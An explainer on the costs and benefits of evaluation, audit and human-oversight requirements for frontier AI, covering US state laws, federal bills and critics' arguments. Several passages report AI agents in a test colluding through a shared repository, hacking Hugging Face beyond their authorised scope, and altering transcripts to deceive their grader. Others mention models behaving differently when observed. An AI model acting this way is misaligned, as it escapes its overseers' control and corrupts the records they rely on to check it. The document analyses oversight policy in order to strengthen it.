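# Costs and benefits of evaluation and oversight requirements for capable AI systems

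## What the requirements ask for, and of whom

Evaluation and oversight requirements are duties to test an AI system, publish information about it, let outsiders check its developer, or keep people able to stop it. A law, a contract or a public promise can impose these duties. They concern capable AI systems, which do professional-level work across many tasks. These systems often work as agents, which are programs that use software tools and work through long series of steps with little supervision. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the leading models now solve multistep problems on their own, and that some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised.

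The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 concentrated on managing AI risks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, the Trump administration focused instead on winning a race with China and removing regulation it considered burdensome, while states kept passing their own laws. Pressure on Washington rose in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. In September, several heads of AI companies called for slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the bills that followed or gained attention as a result. None had become law by early December.

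An evaluation is a planned test of what a system can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards prevent. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can break into a given piece of software, whether it tries to do so against its instructions, and whether it refuses to help a user with a break-in. An audit is an independent check of whether a developer does what a law or its own published rules say. An auditor can sometimes do this without interacting with the model. If a developer has promised to test whether each release helps with biological weapons, that test is an evaluation, and an audit checks whether somebody ran it and whether the person who approved the release had seen the result. Oversight is a broader term, meaning that people or institutions can see what a system or its developer does and can correct or stop it.

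The laws apply mainly to frontier developers, companies that train models using more than a legal threshold of computing power. California sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, meaning the calculations done in training. The European Union sets it at 10^25, a tenth as much. Computing power is only a rough stand-in for capability, but a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. Most of the American laws also have a size test, so the heavier duties fall only on rich companies. A firm that buys access to a model and uses it to answer customers' letters has no duties under those laws.

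### Four kinds of requirement

**Testing before release.** Someone has to evaluate the system after training and before it reaches users. The developer supplies most of the staff, computing power and time, though taxpayers pay for evaluators who work for the government. Many of those who benefit are not customers. For example, a good test gives some protection to a hospital whose network an AI agent might attack, even if the hospital never buys the model.

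The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed such rule now in operation. It sets out steps developers can take to comply with the EU AI Act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, developers that sign the Code should engage independent external evaluators for each new frontier model and give them adequate time before release, with at least twenty business days recommended. Adequate access may include the model's written reasoning and a version with few of its usual safeguards, because the model's refusal can hide an ability that an attacker would later find a way to use. Developers need not bring in outside evaluators for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

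**Publication and reporting.** California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect their models' weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) from theft. A company that breaks its published commitments can be fined. This approach spares lawmakers from writing technical standards for a technology that changes every few months, but it leaves much of the standard to the company, which can limit its obligations by promising little.

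These duties require a framework before a system's release, a report at release, and incident reports afterwards. SB 53 also covers systems that are never released, since large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, by default every three months. The developer pays for the lawyers and safety staff who write these documents. Regulators and researchers gain information they could not otherwise get, as do competitors, who can learn from a fault in another developer's model.

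Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028. The National Law Review, a legal news service, reports that the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and must assess both the company's compliance and its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. Because the audits are annual and not tied to releases, one can fall well before or after any particular release.

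The developer pays the auditor, which is a problem because the attorney general, the company's customers and the public rely on the report. California has started to build institutions to address this. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

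**Human oversight during use.** These requirements oblige someone to watch a system while it works, approve some of its actions, or keep the ability to shut it down. Whoever runs the system, which may be the developer or a business customer, bears the cost for as long as it operates, whereas a pre-release test happens once per model. The benefits go to the people affected by the system's actions.

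The frontier laws of the three states address this kind of requirement least. Proposals for it have multiplied since the Hugging Face breach. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill would therefore seem not to cover the breach, which preceded it by days. This is a good reason to check at what stage of a system's life any proposed duty begins.

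### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Dates | Penalties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers training with at least 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | Kodama and Chen |
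| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, much as in California | Similar to California, with a more detailed framework; report incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | Civil penalties | Kodama and Chen |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; most duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Framework, transparency reports, annual independent audit; report incidents within 72 hours | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | National Law Review |
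| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver | Assess and manage severe risks; under the Code, use external evaluators and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Code in use since August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Enforcement by the European Commission | Kodama and Chen |
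| US executive order on advanced AI security | Developers that choose to take part | Give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Order of 2 June 2026 | None | MeriTalk |
| White House Accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives signed | Have internal and external auditors assess safety | Signed September 2026; deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring external auditors | None | AP |

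*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three state laws. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal reporting of risks and whistleblower protection (Tam, *United States*).

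Reporting deadlines differ more than the other requirements. A developer that discovers a critical incident has 15 days to report it to California and 72 hours to report it to Illinois. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. In practice, a company that operates in all these places will have to plan around the shortest deadline.

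The fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so a single $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, although penalties can add up across violations. Illinois also charges $1,000 a day for a missing registration. At these levels, companies probably comply more to protect their reputations and limit their legal liability than to avoid the fines.

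The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen report that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, so signing gives a developer some predictability.

Both federal measures, the June order and the accord, are voluntary. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an edition of the newsletter Transformer, reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has since set the 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. If the developers meet it, they will have auditors at work a year before Illinois requires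 any, but without a statute specifying what those auditors must examine or publish.

California may soon go well beyond requiring publication and reporting. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing through training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations also propose a power to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to design their own successors. These proposals are not yet law, and developers in California must currently comply with SB 53.

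### The federal bills

Four bills in Congress would replace voluntary testing with mandatory testing. They differ most on who does the testing and what happens to a release if the government has not yet reached a decision, and these two differences determine much of their cost.

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) gives the government the largest role. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties, emergency powers against dangerous models, and minimum federal rules that states may strengthen. A discussion draft followed in early December. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies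 deploy them, publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI evaluation, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require specified levels of human oversight. Most of this would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would take effect almost at once.

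Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, not government staff, would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the June order is less voluntary in practice than its text says.

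The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began in July as a joint bill of Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It also relies on independent verification organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that its lowest tier covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, which would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a framework, register and undergo an annual audit. The spending test matters because the stricter duties in California and Illinois depend on revenue of $500 million, so a laboratory with enormous investment and few sales could escape them.

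As first introduced, FRONTIER would let a developer release a model unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an emergency order. The developer could then seek a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could afterwards go to court. Office of Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the penalty as up to $10 million per violation per day, a different order of magnitude from the state fines. That version would also have barred states from adding new duties of the same kind. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it would not override stricter state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

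The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, is narrower in scope. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and the agency would check it for serious cyber capabilities and the ability to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer prefers the government to private testers because he thinks outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances. The review would last 30 days and could run for another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

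Under MONITOR, a slow regulator delays the developer, potentially indefinitely. Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, the wait for the review itself ends after 60 days, and the public bears the risk if the review is unfinished. FRONTIER has no standing wait and depends on an official noticing the danger in time. Delay and danger remain under all of these designs, so a legislator comparing them is largely choosing who bears each.

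The federal bills' prospects are uncertain. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January must start again, and President Trump has resisted measures that he thinks would hold the industry back. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported a Senate draft in September that would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

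### How to judge one of these duties

Someone who has to decide whether a given requirement is worth having can take the questions in this order:

1. State the objection to the requirement as a claim that evidence could refute.
2. Check the claims about performance and safety on which the objection rests, and find out who other than the developer has confirmed them.
3. Count the costs, including staff time, delayed or restricted use, and hours of human review.
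4. Count the benefits, which means the faults that evaluation finds, the decisions that developers change as a result, and the harm that people avoid.
5. Look for failure, especially tests that reassure everyone and could not have found the fault.
6. Weigh the costs against the benefits, and see how far the answer depends on the least certain figures.

We weigh costs against benefits last because the comparison is only as reliable as the figures behind it. We also have to weigh each duty separately, since an incident report due within 15 days and a licence to release a model have very different costs, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

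## The argument that capable systems do not need them

Critics of evaluation and oversight requirements often make several arguments at once. In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, attacked a plan for a federal body that would test and approve models before release, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him at length. He predicted that the queue would slow companies down horribly, that China would win, and that the plan would end in regulatory capture, with companies controlling the body meant to regulate them. These claims need different evidence. For example, release dates could show whether a queue had formed, but not who controlled the regulator.

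The case against the requirements rests on six claims, and several of the people who make these claims accept some requirements. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), includes a national standard for model transparency, although the firm opposes rules on how companies develop models.

### The cost is out of proportion and hits small firms hardest

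Every company has to read the law, write a framework and deal with an auditor, whatever its size. These costs are largely fixed, so they take a bigger share of a small company's budget. If small companies also build the less dangerous systems, a rule that covers everyone takes the biggest share of budget from the companies whose compliance does the least to protect the public.

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make this case for a16z in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They expect steep compliance costs to produce "a more concentrated AI market and fewer choices for consumers". Their firm invests in start-ups and would gain if legislators agreed, but their reasoning does not depend on the firm's interest.

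*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) is about AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in hiring, lending, health care and many other areas. Rinehart imagines a community bank that uses automated credit scoring to lend to people whom other banks neglect. The bank might drop the software rather than spend $3 million on compliance, and those customers would then get less credit. Rinehart estimated the costs by asking four language models, and he warns that the results vary widely.

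The obvious remedy is to exempt small firms. Appenzeller and Perault themselves propose revenue thresholds, and California and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When Rinehart applied his method to New York's RAISE Act, which was still a bill, he estimated that compliance would take roughly one full-time employee in the first year. His bank example is therefore a fair objection to AB 1018 but a poor one to the frontier laws. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* responds that a threshold can subject a fast-growing start-up to the same duties as the largest companies in the world. This makes it hard to set the threshold, but a company with $500 million in revenue can presumably afford a compliance officer.

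To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare the staff hours that firms just above and just below a threshold spend on compliance, before and after the rule takes effect. It would also help to know whether firms limit their revenue or the size of their training runs to stay below the threshold, because compliance budgets would not include that cost.

### Delay forfeits benefits and hands the lead to rivals

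A useful system starts helping people when they can use it, so a rule that delays its release loses some of that benefit. Foreign developers do not have to wait. If a country that falls behind in AI cannot easily catch up, the rule also makes it lose its lead, and the dangerous capability still arrives from abroad.

President Trump holds an extreme form of the premise about the lead. On 14 September 2026 he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump on AI*. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 used milder language, calling AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", as quoted by the trade news site Construction Dive.

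This objection applies only to duties that make a developer wait. The publication and reporting duties in California's SB 53 do not require developers to wait for approval. CSIS points out that the Action Plan itself recommends building an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and keeping the government at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks. The administration seems to object to compulsion and delay more than to testing.

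When a rule imposes a wait, its length matters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. If so, a 60-day review like the one in the Gottheimer and Lawler bill could use up much of a developer's lead in the market, though it would not stop the developer from training its next model. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the competitive disadvantage when he endorsed slower development in September. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails,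 says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026).

The deciding evidence is how much delay the rule itself causes. To measure this, an investigator would need to know when the developer was otherwise ready to release each model, when it released the model, and why the dates differed. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Meta chose to hold back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security. If developers already wait that long, a 60-day government review may add no delay when it runs alongside their own work, but it adds 60 days when it starts only after they have finished.

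### Present tests do not measure the risks that matter

Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagine an attacker who uses AI to trick an employee of a large company into giving up a password. The attacker scans social media, picks out people who have posted personal details, and writes each of them a convincing email. No single step is malicious. The harm comes from combining the steps, which happens only in the attacker's own software.

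Whether a capability does harm depends on its context, which is missing from a test before release, so the test cannot track the harm and is not worth requiring. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that "ex ante approaches", which try to establish the risks before deployment, "are poorly suited to AI". They would put the effort into resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Email filters, faster repair of software flaws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA help whatever model an attacker uses.

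Narayanan and Kapoor are convincing about misuse that consists of ordinary steps, but their argument is weaker for abilities that are dangerous in almost any context. An evaluator can measure whether a model finds and exploits unknown software flaws without knowing who will use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider government review before release. Narayanan and Kapoor do support some requirements: transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, reports of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers.

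Researchers could test this objection by comparing the results of pre-release evaluations with the incidents that follow. They can do so only if developers report incidents, so a reporting requirement would supply the evidence for judging a testing requirement. Researchers would also need to account for the safeguards that developers add to models that look dangerous in testing, since those models may cause few incidents because the test worked. If test scores still don't predict incidents after this adjustment, the critics are right about those tests, and legislators should stop requiring them.

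### Overseers make a better system worse

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The system does the task better than the people who would oversee it.
2. When a worse judge can delay or overrule a better one, the results get worse on average.
3. Human oversight gives the worse judge that power.
4. So a duty to oversee the system makes its results worse.

Rinehart comes close to this argument. He objects to the assumption that "mandating human oversight automatically produces better outcomes, regardless of cost or context". He imagines a health system that goes back to prioritising patients by hand, more slowly and with more errors, because the rules have made its AI too expensive. He also grants that oversight has clear value in high-stakes decisions, so his claim is more modest than the four lines above. The stronger version still deserves scrutiny because it becomes more tempting as models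 improve.

The first premise, that the system is capable, can only be established by an evaluation. Suppose a company tells a hospital that its system prioritises emergency patients better than the nurses do, and that the nurses should therefore stop checking it. The company can know that its system is better only if somebody has given the same cases to the system and to the nurses, found out later which patients were really urgent, and counted the mistakes. Unless somebody independent of the company has confirmed the result of that evaluation, the premise is the company's opinion of its own product. If somebody has, the system has already undergone the kind of check that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. It is circular to exempt a system from evaluation because of competence that only an evaluation could establish. At most, the argument could count against human review during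 use, once an evaluation has taken place.

A defender could answer that the evidence need not come from a legally required test, because customers try products, keep the ones that work and drop the rest. A long history of use can be good evidence, but only if somebody records the failures. Customers also mostly notice the failures that affect them, not harm to outsiders.

Checking a result is often easier than producing it, which weakens another reply the defender could make, that less able people are in no position to judge. A weak chess player can count how many games a chess engine wins, and a nurse who would have missed a diagnosis can read the biopsy report. Checking is harder when nobody has a clear result to compare. Nat Purser, whose institute supports audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. This is a good reason to develop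 better checks, but it is not evidence for a claim that nobody has been able to check.

The second premise fails as a general rule because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose that a reviewer can only pause an agent's action, and that a harmful action does 100 times as much harm as a needless pause. Let *p* be the share of pauses that stop a harmful action. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, pausing does more good than harm when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/101, so a reviewer who is wrong in 99 pauses out of 100 is still worth having. The figures are invented, but in many real decisions, such as whether to let an agent delete a company's records, a harmful action would do far more damage than a needless pause. The objection is stronger when a needless intervention does as much harm as the mistake it would prevent. The reviewer then has to be right more than half the time,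 which a weaker judge may not manage.

Average competence also does not show what a system will do outside the actions and targets its operator has authorised. The breach of Hugging Face in July is the clearest example. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, it began in a test of how well OpenAI's agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents began to communicate through a software repository shared by their test environments, and they worked together to hack Hugging Face. They then tried to trick the automated grader by altering the transcripts of their actions. Less skilled agents would probably have failed to get in. The skill that earns a high score on such a test also makes a breach possible, so a high score is no reason to watch the system less closely.

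One version of the argument is sound. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a system would have to "demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts" before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They are describing how organisations adopt technology, but this would also make a good rule for reducing scrutiny. Suppose independent checks show that the hospital's system makes fewer mistakes than the nurses, and that the nurses' corrections introduce more errors than they remove. The hospital could then reasonably check a sample of cases instead of every one.

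That permission should cover only the version of the system, the task and the tools for which the record exists. A new model, or the same model with access to patients' prescriptions, needs new evidence. Some checking also has to continue so that people notice if performance declines. It is also needed because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. If a system can tell when people are watching, its record under observation may overstate how well it behaves.

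For any particular task, the best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned cases to the system alone or to the system with human review. An independent assessor would score the results, counting both the errors that reviewers removed and those they introduced. The assessor would need to count actions outside the authorised scope separately, because a few of them may barely change a good average score.

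### Liability, reputation and later correction are enough

A developer whose system does harm can lose lawsuits and customers. It also knows the system better than a regulator does, and it can correct or withdraw a faulty system after release. On this view, the developer already has enough reason to take care, and a legal duty to test adds only expense.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this case in September 2026. ABC News reports that he wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace safe training requires, and that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm. David Sacks went further in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), writing that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down without asking anyone's permission if they found their unreleased models frightening. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed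 Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also thinks market pressure will hold companies to account.

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* adds an argument about aim: "Regulating development is a bank shot; regulating harm aims straight at the target." If the goal is to prevent fraud, a16z would prosecute fraudsters before it asked every toolmaker to assess how someone might misuse its tool. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes a related point about proportion, since liability grows with what a product does, whereas an audit is a fixed cost.

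Self-driving cars give the argument some support. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise was due to shut down and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety contributed to the difference. But they also say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so the best example of market discipline also involves a regulator with the power to stop a company.

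Markets work less well when the victims are not customers. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, meatpacking and mining. Others bore much of the cost, and this competition ended when regulation made the companies bear it. Liability can have the same effect, but a victim has to prove what caused the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that a future swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fixing problems after release also has limits, because a developer can change a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall published weights.

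Sacks also overlooks competition between developers when he advises a company to slow down on its own. A company that slows down may lose business to one that does not, and Amodei wants regulation partly because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

Zuckerberg accepts outside checks but opposes making them mandatory. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him calling independent evaluators "industry best practice". An episode at OpenAI shows why a mandate might matter. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, evaluators with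 no legal right of access depend on the company's goodwill.

Incidents that hurt bystanders would be the most informative test, since market pressure is weakest in those cases. If companies usually compensate the people hurt and change their practices before any authority tells them to, the case for additional duties is much weaker.

### The rules entrench incumbents

In September 2026, Vice President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" for so many frontier companies to be begging for regulation, and compared it to a Trojan horse (posted by Rupar, 2026). IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) adds that he still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address risks.

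Vance goes further than the complaint about cost and suspects that large firms want the burden on small ones. Large companies have the money and expertise to shape a rule, and they gain if their rivals cannot afford to comply. The regulator will probably depend on experts with ties to these large companies, and the rule then protects the companies it was meant to restrain.

Regulation has kept out new competitors before. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, did not approve a single new trunk carrier in 40 years, according to Townhall. Critics also see close ties between AI companies and their evaluators. METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach, says that it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative replies that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is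 married to Anthropic's president. Market concentration could also make everyone less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when many applications depend on the same model, an attacker can exploit one flaw in all of them.

A company's motive for supporting a rule is weak evidence of the rule's effect, however. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark defended the company's support for SB 53 by arguing that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. He has a point. A duty that begins at $500 million in revenue is a poor way to keep challengers out, because it burdens the established companies and spares most of their challengers.

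Incumbents may also use their influence to weaken rules, a form of capture that would leave the public with too little oversight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law, and judges it not clearly better than passing nothing. Among the complaints he lists is Nathan Calvin's objection that the draft also seemed to set a very high bar for the federal government to block a company's systems.

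The airline precedent fits licensing best, because the Board decided who could enter the market. An agency that had to approve every advanced model, as under the MONITOR Act, would have similar power, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework gives officials no control over entry. Legislators who choose licensing anyway can require evaluators to disclose their funding and can set the same deadline for every applicant. They should also publish how long each approval takes. If the agency takes three weeks to approve an incumbent's model and three months to approve a similar one from a newcomer, the difference will be strong evidence for the critics.

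## When a performance claim counts as knowledge

Several of these objections depend on a claim that a system already performs well or is already safe, and that claim usually comes from the company that built the system. The claim may well be true, but a legislator still has to ask whether anybody knows that it is. Philosophers have worked out fairly exact conditions for knowing something.

### Being right by luck

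Suppose the manager of the hospital in the earlier example reads in a brochure that the company's system outperforms the nurses. She believes it, and it happens to be true. Most philosophers would say she doesn't know it, because the brochure would probably have contained the same sentence even if the system were worse.

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) gives a more extreme case. A man called Humperdink learns bogus logic from Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud tells him that any statement made of at least 40 alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink uses this rule to conclude that one such statement is true. He cannot be wrong, because one of the alternatives is "I exist", but he hasn't noticed that alternative. His belief is guaranteed to be true but is still unjustified, because a worthless rule produced it.

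Goldman concluded that a belief's justification depends on what caused it, which led to the theory called reliabilism. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) uses his definition of a reliable process as one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. In the simplest reliabilist account of knowledge, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process formed the belief.

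A developer might welcome this theory because, on its simplest version, a nurse who follows a reliable system's recommendations is justified in her beliefs even if nobody ever tested the system. She is forming those beliefs by a reliable process. That seems right about her beliefs concerning particular patients, but the manager's belief is about the system itself, and it came from reading a brochure. The reliability of that process depends on how often companies print such claims when they are false.

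The manager also decides on behalf of other people, so she needs some reason to think her source is reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* similarly argues that no one responsible for a computational system can simply assume its results are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

### What a developer's word is worth

Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may accept testimony, meaning another person's say-so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. Others, such as Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, let the hearer accept what she hears unless something counts against it.

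The dispute matters less once the hearer knows something about the speaker. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a driver in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver may be entitled to believe the descriptions. But whichever theory is right, he loses that entitlement if he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

A speaker's financial interest is a reason to doubt a claim, though a weaker one than knowing the speaker was blindfolded. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that the companies distorted anything, because they may mostly fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Either way, a reader learns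 little from one more favourable company-sponsored study when nearly all of them are favourable.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use to choose between experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, what others think of their competence, their interests, and their track records. Agreement is probably the easiest of these to misread. Let H be the claim that a system works, D the developer's statement that it does, and R a second source saying the same. The strength of the two statements together is

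P(D and R | H) / P(D and R | not H) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not H)] × [P(R | D and H) / P(R | D and not H)].

If the second source is a reseller who repeats whatever the developer says, the last fraction is 1 and the reseller adds nothing. A journalist who passes on 40% of the developer's true claims and 40% of its false ones also adds nothing. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. But the arithmetic still holds wherever the second source is as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one. An auditor who only reads the developer's summary comes close to this, unlike one who reruns the test.

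A system's report about itself is weaker evidence still. The developer's training shaped what the system says, so its report doesn't independently confirm the developer's claim. The fault that makes the system fail at a task may also stop it from noticing the failure. Records that an agent can edit deserve the same caution, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to alter the transcripts their grader would read.

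The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what to believe when all the experts may have biases or interests that differ from ours. A legislator is in roughly this position when hearing from a developer, its rivals, and evaluators who depend on developers for access. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether outsiders reliably reach better judgments by assessing the people who testify. These doubts are a reason to put less effort into ranking reputations and more into tests whose results an outsider can check.

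### How far a report should move belief

An example shows how much the source can matter. Suppose 200 systems are on offer, and only 100 do what their developers claim. A buyer who picks one at random starts with even odds that it works.

Developers report success for 99 of the good systems and 80 of the bad ones. Of these 179 reports, 99 are true, so hearing one raises the buyer's confidence from 50% to about 55%. An independent test passes 95 of the good systems and 10 of the bad ones. Of these 105 passes, 95 are correct, so a pass raises her confidence from 50% to about 90%. By Bayes' theorem, a buyer with any other starting confidence can multiply her odds that the system is good by the ratio of the two rates, which is 99/80 for the developer's report and 95/10 for a pass on the test.

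| Confidence beforehand | After the developer reports success | After the system passes the independent test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 51% |
| 50% | 55% | 90% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

The top row shows the risk of relying on one good test. If the claim is true of only a tenth of systems, a buyer can be only slightly more than 50% confident that it is true of a system that passes.

Developers' bad news about their own systems is much stronger evidence than their good news. In the example, developers admit failure for one good system and 20 bad ones, so an admission lowers the buyer's confidence that the system is good to about 5%, as much as failing the independent test would. Incident reports can therefore be valuable even from a company whose praise for its own product is nearly worthless.

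Independence alone does not make a test informative. If 80 of the 100 bad systems passed, a pass would raise the buyer's confidence only to 54%, slightly less than the developer's word would. The most useful question for an evaluator is therefore how often a bad system would pass. Evaluators can estimate this by running the test on systems with known faults, including faults they planted.

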